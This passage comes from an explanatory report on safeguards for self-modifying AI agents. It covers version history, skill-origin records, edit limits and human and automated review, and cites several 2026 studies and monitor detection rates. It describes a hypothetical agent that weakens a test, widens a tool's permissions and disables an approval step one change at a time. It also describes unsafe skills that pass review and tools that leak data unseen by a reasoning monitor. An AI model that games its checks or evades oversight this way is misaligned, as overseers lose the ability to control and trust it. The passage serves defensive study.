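| Saved versions | A bad revision that someone notices later | A decline that nobody notices, or harm already done outside the saved files |
| Records of which lessons shaped which | False lessons derived from one already known to be false | A false lesson that nobody has identified yet |
| Limits on what the agent may edit | Changes to tests, permissions or unrelated instructions | A false or unsafe lesson written where edits are allowed |
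| Human review | A visible mistake or an unnecessary permission | A plausible lesson that fails only in a later situation |

Restoring an old version would remove the git hook skill but would not retrieve the passwords. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends authorization and physical or spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

Records of origin work best combined with saved versions. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that links each version of a skill to its parent, the trajectories behind it and its test results. Someone who finds a false lesson can then look up what came from it. The records are less useful for working out which lesson caused a particular failure. In one run reported in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), 43.3% of recorded skill retrievals were of skills from other tasks, but the logs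 couldn't show how much these skills influenced the agent's next actions, since an agent may retrieve a skill and ignore it.

A series of small changes can defeat limits on what an agent may edit. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then disables the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who sees each change separately might allow all three. It is safer to compare the agent's total permissions with those it started with, and to prevent it from changing the tests and approval steps.

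Human reviewers can apply knowledge that the agent lacks. Someone who knows how phone support works could have questioned the rule about transferring a customer after three explanations. But unsafe skills often look legitimate. In Mao and colleagues' study, a judge model rated how normal each skill's unsafe step would look to a reviewer, and AutoSkill's unsafe skills averaged about 4 out of 5 on all four agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that a skill may be harmless until it meets particular stored data, so running it under realistic conditions can reveal problems that reading it would miss.

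A reviewer can also watch the agent's reasoning as it works. Das and colleagues built an automated monitor that did this for one model. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had revised its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when it had revised its tools. A faulty tool can leak information while the agent's reasoning looks normal, so the reviewer also has to inspect the tool's output.
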